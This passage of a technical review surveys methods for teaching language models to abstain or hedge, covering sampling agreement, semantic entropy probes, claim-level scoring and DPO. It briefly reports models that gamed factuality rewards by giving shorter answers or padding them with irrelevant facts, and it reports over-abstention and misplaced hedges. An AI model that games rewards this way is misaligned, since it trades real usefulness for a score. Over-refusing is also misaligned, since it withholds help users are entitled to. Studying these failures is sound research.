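Thresholds limit how far this can go. Suppose the label is "answer" whenever more than half the samples agree, and the model is guessing on a question where its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.4. That answer still gets a majority 32% of the time with five samples, 17% with ten and 13% with twenty. These errors all turn guesses into "answer" labels, so adding more questions of the same kind does not remove them. Doubling from five samples to ten nearly halves the errors, but doubling again to twenty removes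 only about a quarter of the rest.

Drawing more samples per question makes sense when suitable questions are scarce, as they may be in a specialised field, or when the labels are for evaluating a model and each one has to be right. For training, a labeller could combine the two approaches by drawing five samples for every question and five more only for those near the threshold. With 20,000 generations, this would cover 3,000 questions and leave enough to resample 1,000 of them. The majority fraction suits this scheme better than uncorrected entropy, whose scale depends on the number of samples.

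## Can a probe on hidden states replace the sampling?

Most of the compute for an agreement label goes to sampling and comparing ten answers. The model's hidden states may indicate how much those answers would vary before it writes any of them. If a simple classifier could predict this variation from the hidden states, a labeller could sample answers to a few thousand questions, train the classifier on the results, and label any number of further questions without sampling.

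### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in the context of the preceding text. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and transforms it, and the model turns the last layer's state into probabilities for the next token (*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, 2025). Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

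A linear probe gives each number in a hidden state $h$ a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{high entropy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

This is logistic regression. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, a total of 4,097 numbers for one layer of Llama-2-7B, and leaves the language model unchanged. If such a simple classifier works, the hidden state must contain the information in an accessible form, although the model may not use it.

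### How to make a semantic entropy probe

Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. For each training question, they stored the hidden states from the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They collected 2,000 pairs of hidden states and entropy for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences, without needing gold answers.

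They then split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that leaves the least variation within the two groups. If $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$, and $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages below and above the threshold, the best threshold is

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma} \left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma} (H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j\ge\gamma} (H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right].$$

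Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.61, 1.50 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.61 and 1.50 gives a total of 0.51. Moving it down past 0.61 raises the total to 1.48, and moving it up past 1.50 raises it to 1.24. The threshold between 0.61 and 1.50 gives the lowest total, so the first three questions count as low and the last two as high.

"High" entropy here is relative to the model and the questions, so the threshold on an easy dataset may be an entropy that would count as low on a hard one. Splitting at the median instead worked slightly less well, and replacing the two classes with graded labels did not improve results in early tests. The probe returns a probability, so using it for abstention still requires choosing a cut-off.

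Kossen and colleagues trained probes at two positions. A probe at the last token of the input, just before the answer begins, needs only one pass over the question and no generated text. A probe at the last token of the answer needs the model to write one answer first, but the hidden state can then reflect that answer. They trained probes on single layers to see where the signal was strongest. For their summary comparisons, they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers.

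### What the 2024 experiments found

Kossen and colleagues tested probes on models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using four question sets. Probes at the end of short answers predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and usually did best in the later layers. Probes placed before the answer did only slightly worse.

Some of the highest figures are on BioASQ, where probes on Llama-2-7B did very well even in the early layers. Many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can therefore predict much of the entropy score by recognising the type of question.

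To check that the probes responded to uncertainty, the team gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Without the passage, the probe gave most questions about a 90% chance of high entropy. Its estimates fell when the passage was added, even though it was trained without passages. This is good evidence, but the test needed a control using passages without the answer, because the probe might respond to any added text. The 26% is puzzling, since the same paper lists 64.8% accuracy for this model on TriviaQA. The prompt or the scoring probably differed.

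The main alternative to the entropy-trained probe has the same design but is trained on whether the model's answer was correct, which requires gold answers. On tasks in the training data, the two probes detected wrong answers about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness-trained probe to 2.8 in favour of the entropy-trained one. On tasks absent from the training data, the entropy-trained probe did better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Neither probe matched full sampling, which needed ten extra answers per question.

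### Is uncertainty easier to read than correctness?

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lead on unseen tasks. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should encode it, whereas correctness depends on the outside world and on labels that may be noisy. They support this with the finding that probes predicted entropy better than they predicted correctness. The second is that a correctness-trained probe may learn patterns that hold only in its training data, such as the model being accurate on a particular topic.

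Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, provide some support for the first explanation. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state with a few active features out of many thousands. They found some features that were more active when Llama-3.1-8B was uncertain but right, and others when it was confident but wrong. The strongest uncertainty features differed between groups by more than six standard deviations, and the incorrectness features by less than 0.8. Switching off a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, while 68% of the incorrectness features they tested made almost no difference when switched off.

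However, their measure of uncertainty was the entropy over four answer letters in a multiple-choice exam. The model computes those four probabilities directly from its last hidden state, so this entropy must be readable from that state. Semantic entropy describes whole answers that the model has not yet written, so one hidden state may not contain it. Correctness was also partly readable, since just three features linked to both uncertainty and error predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.79.

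The second explanation has stronger support. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained correctness probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The labels came from outside the model in both cases, so the source of the labels alone can't explain the poor transfer. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several different directions in hidden states that predict correctness. Probes may transfer poorly because the direction they learn from one dataset predicts correctness less well in another.

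This weakens the case for entropy as a training target. For their summary comparisons, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, and Cho and colleagues' correctness probes transferred worst when trained that way. Cho and colleagues' probes classified answers supplied by a dataset, not the models' own, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A fairer test would train both kinds of probe on the same mixture of datasets and test them on a dataset left out of it.

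### Later tests

Two Oxford studies repeated the comparison on familiar data, with probes placed before the answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used seven in the same range. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

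| Test | Full sampling | Entropy-trained probe | Correctness-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, four models | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ, four models | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA, four models | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA, seven models | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU, seven models | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The entropy-trained probe scored 4 to 9 points lower than sampling. It also did worse than the correctness-trained probe in four of the five tests, whereas the two were roughly equal in 2024. The four-model study had only 150 test questions per dataset, so its smaller differences are weak evidence, but the seven-model study used 1,000 and its results point in the same direction. These comparisons don't test the claimed advantage on unseen tasks.

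The gap between probe and sampling also varies widely across models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, replacing sampling with an entropy-trained probe lowered the score by 16 points for Llama 3.2 3B but by less than one for Gemma 3 4B. On MedicalQA, the probe for Ministral 8B scored 0.539, barely better than guessing, while sampling scored 0.772. Anyone planning to use a probe should therefore first check it against sampling on their own model and questions.

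Phillips, Wu and colleagues tried to improve on the probe by predicting the whole distribution of meanings instead of a single high-or-low label. They sampled 32 answers to each training question and converted each answer into an embedding $z$. A small neural network then learned to predict, from the hidden state alone, where those embeddings would lie:

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_k \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\big(z;\, \mu_k(h), \sigma_k^2(h)\big).$$

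Each term is a bell-shaped distribution over answers with its own weight, centre and width, and a wide spread of these distributions indicates uncertainty. The method could identify whether an answer belonged to a question, but it was worse than the simple probe at detecting wrong answers, scoring 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues got better results by feeding the outputs of the entropy-trained and correctness-trained probes into a second logistic regression. On TriviaQA, this combination scored 0.82 on average, practically the same as sampling, and it doesn't require sampling when the model is in use. It did worse on BioASQ (0.73) and MedicalQA (0.66), and it needs gold answers for training.

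*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, includes a method called "semantic entropy probe" but trains it on correctness labels instead of semantic entropy, so its results for that method don't test an actual semantic entropy probe.

For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the evidence comes from probes trained to predict correctness. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that after only a few tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be right. After eight tokens, it beat the best combination of next-token entropy and length by more than 21 AUROC points. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a probe between the reasoning and the answer. With models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, it outperformed the models' stated confidence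 on all four question sets. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy might work as well there, but the reasoning can change between samples, so the hidden state before the reasoning starts may contain little information about the final answers.

### A gate before the answer

The simplest use of a probe for abstention involves no fine-tuning. The model processes the question, and the probe uses one hidden state to estimate the chance of high entropy. If that chance exceeds a cut-off, the software replies "I don't know" before the model writes anything. The model has to process the question anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and each declined question saves the computation needed to generate an answer. *LatentRefusal* (2026) uses a similar gate for questions to databases, with a probe trained on whether the database can answer them. Because the language model's weights don't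 change, the gate can't damage its other abilities. The gate requires access to hidden states, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

Choosing the cut-off requires some gold answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues set a target error rate, picked the most permissive cut-off that met it on held-out questions, and checked the result on new ones. Over targets from 5% to 30%, the actual error rate on TriviaQA missed the target by 8 percentage points on average, whether the gate used the entropy-trained probe or full sampling. On BioASQ, the probe missed by 19 points and sampling by 11. In some of these misses, no cut-off met the target and the gate declined every question.

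A trained gate can also fail when users ask new kinds of questions. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of models that read text in images, agreement among samples worked better on new datasets than any of the trained probes. *SeSE* (2025) found that a classifier trained on correctness got substantially worse on unfamiliar data. A probe trained on entropy might hold up better, as it did in 2024. But it still has to extrapolate, while sampling measures the model's answers to the question being asked.

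### A cheap labeller

A probe could also produce labels for fine-tuning. For 100,000 questions without gold answers, taking ten samples and one standard answer each requires 1.1 million generations. With a probe, a labeller could sample only 2,000 questions, which takes 22,000 generations, and use the probe to label the other 98,000. Questions that the probe labels "answer" still need a standard answer as the training target, so the total is at most 120,000 generations. At the earlier upper estimate of $32 per 20,000 short answers, the bill falls from $1,760 to at most $192, and the labeller also avoids most of the comparisons between answers. For a set of only 2,000 questions, the probe saves no generations, because training it requires all the samples.

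However, replacing sampling with a probe makes the labels noisier. If high-entropy and low-entropy questions are equally common, and the probe's scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would disagree with the sampled label on 23% of questions, even with the best cut-off. It would disagree on 12% at an AUROC of 0.95 and on 36% at 0.70. Because so many questions are available, the labeller can discard the doubtful ones. Keeping only the half with the most extreme scores would reduce the 23% to 11%.

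No published experiment seems to have trained a model to abstain using only labels from an entropy-trained probe. Tjandra and colleagues sampled answers to every training question. The nearest precedent, *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), predates semantic entropy probes. In it, Liang, Song and colleagues scored each answer by adding four numbers: a probe's estimate of whether the model knew the subject, the answer's similarity to the model's other answers, and two measures of its similarity to a reference answer. They used the totals to sort questions into known, unknown and mixed. For unknown questions, they trained a reward model to prefer an admission of uncertainty to a wrong answer, then used it in reinforcement learning. Because the scores were added together and two of them used reference answers, the experiment gives little evidence of how well a probe's labels would work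 alone.

Xi and colleagues used labels from a probe alone to train reasoning models to state their confidence, though not to abstain. They sampled 20 answers to each question, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited text. On unfamiliar datasets, this reduced Qwen3-14B's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.542 to 0.113. When they instead used answer frequency, which is close to the majority fraction, as the label, the error fell only to 0.236.

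The probe's labels even did better than labels based on the share of sampled answers that were correct, which reached 0.227, although that share was the better estimate of the model's accuracy on each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the model's hidden states. The same could be true of abstention labels. But they trained their probe on gold answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, so the experiment does not show that a probe trained without gold answers would do as well.

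The probe was also much better at telling which questions the model knew than at picking the right answer from several samples. Giving every answer to a question the same averaged score reduced the error further, to 0.099. This suits abstention training, which often needs only one label per question.

A probe has to match the model's hidden states, and fine-tuning changes them, so a labeller who wants fresh labels after a round of training should fit a new probe. Xi and colleagues rechecked which layer to use even when they only raised the sampling temperature.

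### Errors the probe learns

Some of the noise in the training labels does little harm. Suppose that sampling too few answers flips each high-or-low label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the question. The probe then learns

$$P(\text{labelled high} \mid h) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,P(\text{truly high} \mid h).$$

If each label is flipped with a probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, a probe trained on the noisy labels should rank the questions in the same order as one trained on clean labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. In practice, flips are more common near the threshold, but with enough training questions a probe can still average out many of them.

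A probe can also distinguish questions that sampling scores the same. If all ten samples agree on each of two questions, the probe may still give a higher score to the one that resembles questions with scattered answers. Phillips, Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why their predicted distributions beat the measured spread of 32 samples on TriviaQA for four of the seven models.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also learns its systematic errors. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would mark the Sydney question "answer". Cho and colleagues make this criticism of semantic entropy probes. A probe trained on correctness can sometimes do better on common misconceptions. Questions with many right answers cause the opposite error by teaching the probe to mark similar questions "I don't know".

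The probe also learns the biases of the judge that clustered the training answers. If an entailment model often splits long answers that mean the same thing, the probe may learn to treat any question that invites a long answer as uncertain. Since only the training questions need clustering, it is more practical to use a better judge for them. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which adapts these probes to models that consult retrieved documents, used both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the answers, and counted two answers as equivalent only if both models judged them equivalent. This makes false merges rarer but false splits more common, and the probe would learn those splits too.

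## How does this work for long answers made of many claims?

A biography can be right about someone's profession and wrong about their birthday. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1-7B to write short biographies, the average text made 26 claims (single checkable statements, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello"), of which 14 were right and 12 wrong. One label for the whole text doesn't work, because "Answer" would keep the 12 wrong claims in the training data and "I don't know" would discard the 14 right ones.

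Measuring agreement between whole texts doesn't work either. Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, because each includes details that the other leaves out. Ten samples would therefore form ten clusters and give the maximum entropy, whether the person is famous or obscure, and every request for a biography would become an "I don't know" example. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports that outright abstention scores badly on long answers because refusing makes a model much less helpful.

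Even a sentence can be too large a unit for measuring confidence, because it can contain several claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that states Amelia Earhart's profession, nationality and date of birth. A model may be confident about only two of these three facts.

### Agreement about a single claim

Tian and colleagues score a text claim by claim, without gold answers:

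1. A model writes several texts for each prompt, such as a request for a biography of Mary Wollstonecraft.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into claims and turns every claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. A model answers each question 20 times, and word matching sorts the answers into clusters.
4. The majority fraction of those 20 answers is the claim's score.
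5. The average over all the claims is the text's score.

The questions have to be specific. If GPT-3.5 asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "cello" and half "basketball", and the model would look unsure of the instrument. A cheaper version skips GPT-3.5 and resamples the names and dates in the text directly. After training on scores from this version, the model got 69% of the claims in biographies right, compared with 84% when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions.

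This score doesn't compare the 20 answers with the claim. If a biography says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, and 19 of the 20 answers say 1955, the claim scores 0.95 even though those answers contradict it. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that the method scores only the questions, not the claims. A biography with the correct year would lead to the same question and roughly the same score. Training on these scores therefore teaches a model more about which facts to mention than about what to say about them. Counting only the answers that match the claim would fix this without more sampling.

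### Learning from pairs of texts

Tian and colleagues compare every two texts written for the same prompt and prefer the one with the higher score. Ten biographies of each of 296 people give 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total, less any ties. The model then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of a text $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy made before DPO began. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, DPO minimises

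$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho(y_l)}{\rho(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one. At the start $\rho$ is 1 for both texts, so the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. If training makes the preferred text ten times as probable as before and the rejected text a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49 at $\beta=0.1$. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

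DPO learns from the differences between two texts, so it tends not to reinforce what they have in common. Fine-tuning on the best text alone would reinforce everything in it, including its mistakes.

The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores were. A pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 counts as much as a pair with 0.90 and 0.30. With 26 claims per text and 20 answers per claim, the difference between two scores can have a standard error of up to 0.03 from sampling noise alone, so preferences between texts with the closest scores are nearly random.

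### How it compares with checking Wikipedia

Tian and colleagues also built a reference-based version. A small Llama model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the text's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The rest of the procedure is the same. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per text, for people and medical conditions that the models had not trained on.

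| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | Reference-free | Reference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong |
| Llama-1, medical answers | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong |
| Llama-2, medical answers | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong |

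On biographies, the reference-based and reference-free versions remove errors about equally well, but only the reference-based one adds correct claims. We would expect this if agreement scores mainly teach a model to avoid doubtful subjects. Llama-1's biographies shrank from 26 claims to between 13 and 14. In one published sample, the plain fine-tuned model's biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani lists 380 grocery outlets, 1,250 stores and 98 manufacturing sites, while the reference-free model's biography includes none of these figures.

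The Llama-1 medical answers are the exception. Reference-free training made them longer, with more right claims and more wrong ones, and accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The questions may be part of the reason. One of the worked examples given to GPT-3.5 turns a symptom of breast cancer into a yes-or-no question. A model that tends to say yes will give the same answer all 20 times, whether or not the symptom is real.

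The method also works on a model that already follows instructions. Reference-free training of Llama-2-Chat cut wrong claims per biography from 6.4 to 4.8 and raised right ones from 19.0 to 20.9, so the training need not reduce detail. All these results come from small test sets of 59 people and 50 medical conditions. Human raters confirmed the accuracy gain from the reference-based version but did not rate the reference-free one.

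The agreement scores and training texts always came from Llama-1, even when the team was training Llama-2. Llama-2's labels were therefore computed from another model's outputs. They still worked, perhaps because both models have high uncertainty about the same kinds of fact, such as exact dates and counts.

A mismatch like this probably lowers accuracy. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on preference pairs made from its own texts and, separately, on pairs made from Mistral-7B's. Accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower with Mistral's pairs on all three test sets. Their method uses outside fact-checking, though, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much borrowed agreement scores would lower accuracy.

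### What 1.5 million samples cost

Training on biographies required about 3,000 texts. With 26 claims per text and 20 samples per claim, that is about 1.5 million short samples, which would cost about $2,500 at the earlier upper estimate of $32 per 20,000 short answers. GPT-3.5 also has to write about 77,000 questions.

Human checking would cost more. Tian and colleagues put the price at about $2,000 for 505 biographies, or nearly $12,000 for 3,000. But an automatic check against Wikipedia takes one judgement per claim instead of 20 samples, so where a good reference text exists, the reference-based version takes less computation and is more accurate. The case for using agreement therefore depends on subjects that no such text covers. Neither of these tasks tests such subjects, because the team chose only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages.

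Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues estimated that running this method on their own training prompts would take 2 million calls to GPT-3.5. Their alternative makes no GPT-3.5 calls. They sample 30 answers to each of about 2,100 prompts, roughly 63,000 in total, and treat every sentence as a claim. They then cluster the sentences from each prompt's 30 answers by their embeddings. A sentence scores +1 if its cluster has at least two members and −1 if it stands alone. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest total scores form the preference pair.

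This shortcut has two weaknesses. Ordinary embeddings of contradictory sentences are often similar, as Hoche and colleagues found, so "born in 1951" and "born in 1955" could count as agreement. And a true but minor fact that only one of the 30 answers mentions looks like a guess. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the language model checks whether each of the other answers entails the claim. That should catch the contradiction, but an answer that doesn't mention the fact still counts against it. Asking a direct question about each claim avoids this second problem but requires the 20 extra samples.

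Accuracy on biographies rose from 55.9% to 58.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 41.7% to 51.8% for the smaller Phi-3-mini. Llama-3's biographies grew from 61 claims to 68, so its wrong claims increased slightly, from about 27 to 29. Phi-3's biographies shrank from 88 claims to 67, and its wrong claims fell from about 52 to 32. More of Phi-3's sentences had no match in its other samples, and since each of these lowers an answer's score by a point, shorter answers tended to score higher.

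### Asking the model whether a claim is true

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 20 samples with one judgement. It shows the model a question and the answer given in the model's own text, asks whether that answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the claim's score. Averaging these scores and training by DPO then works much as before. For 3,000 biographies, this would reduce 1.5 million samples to 77,000 judgements. It also evaluates the claim itself, so a wrong birth year no longer gets a high score just because the model can answer the question.

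The model was overconfident in these judgements, so the team first trained it to make better ones. They had it answer more than 80,000 questions, compared its answers with gold answers, and taught it to call the right ones true and the wrong ones false. The method therefore needs gold answers to train the judge, but no references for the biographies.

This extra training accounts for nearly all of the improvement over resampling. Initially, 40.5% of the claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies were correct. Judging claims without the extra training raised this to 42.7%, the same as the team got when they reran Tian and colleagues' reference-free method. Adding the extra training raised the share of correct claims to 46.5%.

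In that rerun, the reference-free method increased errors per biography from 12.7 to 16.2 for Llama-2 and from 16.9 to 21.3 for Llama-1. The biographies also became longer, whereas in the original experiment they became shorter. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that their small number of training prompts may explain the difference. A higher average agreement score evidently does not guarantee fewer false statements.

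### Leaving a claim out or hedging it

A model that is uncertain of someone's birth year can omit it, or it can hedge by writing "I am not sure when she was born" or by giving a year along with its confidence. Hedging clutters the text more than omission does, but it lets readers see what to look up. If the year is missing, they can't tell whether the model was uncertain of it or left it out as unimportant.

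Preference training on average agreement leads a model to leave out claims it is unsure of rather than say it doesn't know. A sentence admitting ignorance contains no fact to turn into a question, so it has little effect on the score. If the model rarely writes such sentences, few of its preference pairs can teach it to write them.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, train a model to omit uncertain facts so that its answer reaches the accuracy the user asks for. Mistral-7B writes a biography, GPT-4 splits it into facts, and Mistral gives each fact a probability of being true. The team deletes the facts with the lowest probabilities, one at a time, until the share that Wikipedia supports reaches a target, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a paragraph. They repeat this for targets from 10% to 100% and fine-tune Mistral on the results, with the target stated in the prompt.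 Without a reference like Wikipedia, they would have to stop deleting at a fixed confidence, and would miss the targets if the model were overconfident.

When asked for 90% accuracy, the trained model achieved it in 12.6% of its biographies, compared with 3.8% for the original model given the same instruction. At 100%, the figures were 23.6% and zero, so about three-quarters of the trained model's biographies still contained errors. The trained model probably met the stricter target more often than the looser one because it wrote less, and a text with fewer facts is more likely to contain no errors.

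Yang and colleagues teach a model to hedge by checking each claim in a text against outside sources and rewriting the wrong ones as admissions of uncertainty. They also make a bad version that hedges the correct claims and leaves the wrong ones alone. The model first learns to imitate the good version. DPO then trains it to prefer the good version to the original text, and the original to the bad version. They use fact-checking to choose which claims to hedge, but a low majority fraction among the model's samples could be used instead.

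The trained model still omits more claims than it hedges. Mistral-7B's wrong claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per biography, but it wrote only 6.3 hedges, and its correct claims fell from 17.7 to 12.3. Much of this is explained by the training data, in which Yang and colleagues cap the share of hedged claims to keep the text readable and delete any other wrong ones. With a cap of 20%, a text with 17.7 correct claims has room for about four hedges, so more than 23 of the 27.9 wrong claims would be deleted.

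The cap is justified because human raters found biographies with 20% hedging the most helpful, and rated those with 60% as less helpful and less fluent. Hedges can also be misplaced. On LongFact, a set of questions requiring long factual answers, only 55% of the trained Mistral's hedges concerned facts it got wrong when asked directly. The other 45% are the long-form equivalent of over-abstention.

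In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) base the confidence stated for each claim on how often a model's samples agree. They sample many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B, and another language model summarises them in one paragraph that states how confident to be in each claim. If 90% of the samples identify a band as Alt-J and 5% as Blur, the summary gives both names, each with confidence that matches its share of the samples. Fine-tuning on these summaries teaches Llama 2 7B to write this way in a single attempt. This step doesn't require the correct answer to any training question.

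In the second step, a simulated reader sees the model's paragraph and assigns probabilities to possible answers to a related TriviaQA question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so the average reward is highest when the confidence the paragraph conveys matches how often the model is right. If a model is right 60% of the time about a choice between two answers, a paragraph that leads the reader to a 60–40 forecast gets an average reward of −0.67, while one that leads to 90–10 gets −0.98.

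Neither step used biographies, yet both versions of the model wrote biographies with reasonably calibrated confidence. After the agreement step alone, a larger share of the model's claims were correct than for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Band and colleagues attribute this to the model making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. A hedge can also mention only wrong options. One sample gives Ireland or Scotland as the possible birthplace of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who is South African.

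*LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to attach a confidence score to each statement, using a fact-checker's ratings as the target. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proposes making a claim vaguer as a compromise between omitting it and hedging it. Agreement among samples could also guide how specific a claim should be. If 20 answers all place Amelia Earhart's birth in July 1897 but give many different days, the exact date has a low majority fraction, but "July 1897" has a majority fraction of 1 and can stay in the text.

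### How a text scores better by saying less

When a text's score is the average agreement on its claims, adding a claim raises the score only if agreement on that claim is above the average. A fact that 80% of the answers agree on therefore lowers the score of a text that averages 90%, even though most readers would want to know it. The highest-scoring biography would contain only the claim with the most agreement, such as "Yo-Yo Ma is a musician".

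Tian and colleagues' models never shrank their answers to one line. Their training pairs contained only complete short biographies, so a one-line text could never be the preferred answer in DPO, and the reference-based version even added correct claims while training on an average. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the model can try ever shorter answers and be rewarded for each. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only accuracy could lead to much shorter, less detailed answers.

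For DPO, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10% and whose accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points. The second condition also removes the near-ties that make agreement-based pairs noisy. For reinforcement learning, they changed the reward's accuracy term to $F/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in the text and $F$ is the number supported by a web search. A text with one claim scores 0.5 if it is correct, and a text with 20 claims scores 0.95 if all are correct, which creates some incentive to include more correct claims.

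Another solution is to add up the claims instead of averaging them. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being right adds $p-\epsilon$ on average, so it is worth including whenever $p$ exceeds $\epsilon$, however good the rest of the text is. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues' +1 and −1 amount to the same rule with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and agreement in place of correctness. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects detail more directly, by rewarding answers that cover a checklist of facts the original model is known to express correctly.

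But a model rewarded for quantity may pad its answers. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' early models replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The next table shows how different rewards affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six test sets. The last column shows how often another language model rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

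| Reward | Accuracy | Correct claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail produced the best accuracy and the most correct claims, but the least useful answers. Replacing the detail term with a relevance term, in which a language model judges whether the answer is better than the original model's, raised the preference rate above 50%. Accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with the detail term, but less than two points lower than with the accuracy reward alone. Agreement-based rewards would need a similar term, because general facts about immigration law are the kind of claim samples agree on. This term needs no gold answer, so the method would stay reference-free.

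An independent test by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gives reason for caution about all such gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they tried to reproduce five methods, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied each method to the same model, they found no significant improvement over the untrained model, except in two cases on long texts. They gave Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method only a tenth of its original training, so its failure is weak evidence about the full version.

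One of the five, FAITH, uses agreement and semantic entropy to estimate what the model knows. On requests for long texts, its answers shrank to a single word, which Amatya and colleagues attribute to the short gold answers it was fine-tuned on. They also found that the usual accuracy measures count true but irrelevant claims as correct. Removing those claims lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. But irrelevant claims probably don't explain the results of Tian and colleagues, who counted only relevant claims as correct in the medical answers and found that practically every claim in the biographies was about the right person.

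## Does agreement among reasoning chains show when a reasoning model should abstain?

The claims in a biography can be right or wrong separately, but the steps in a solution to a maths problem lead to a single answer, and one bad step can make that answer wrong. Reasoning models write out such steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

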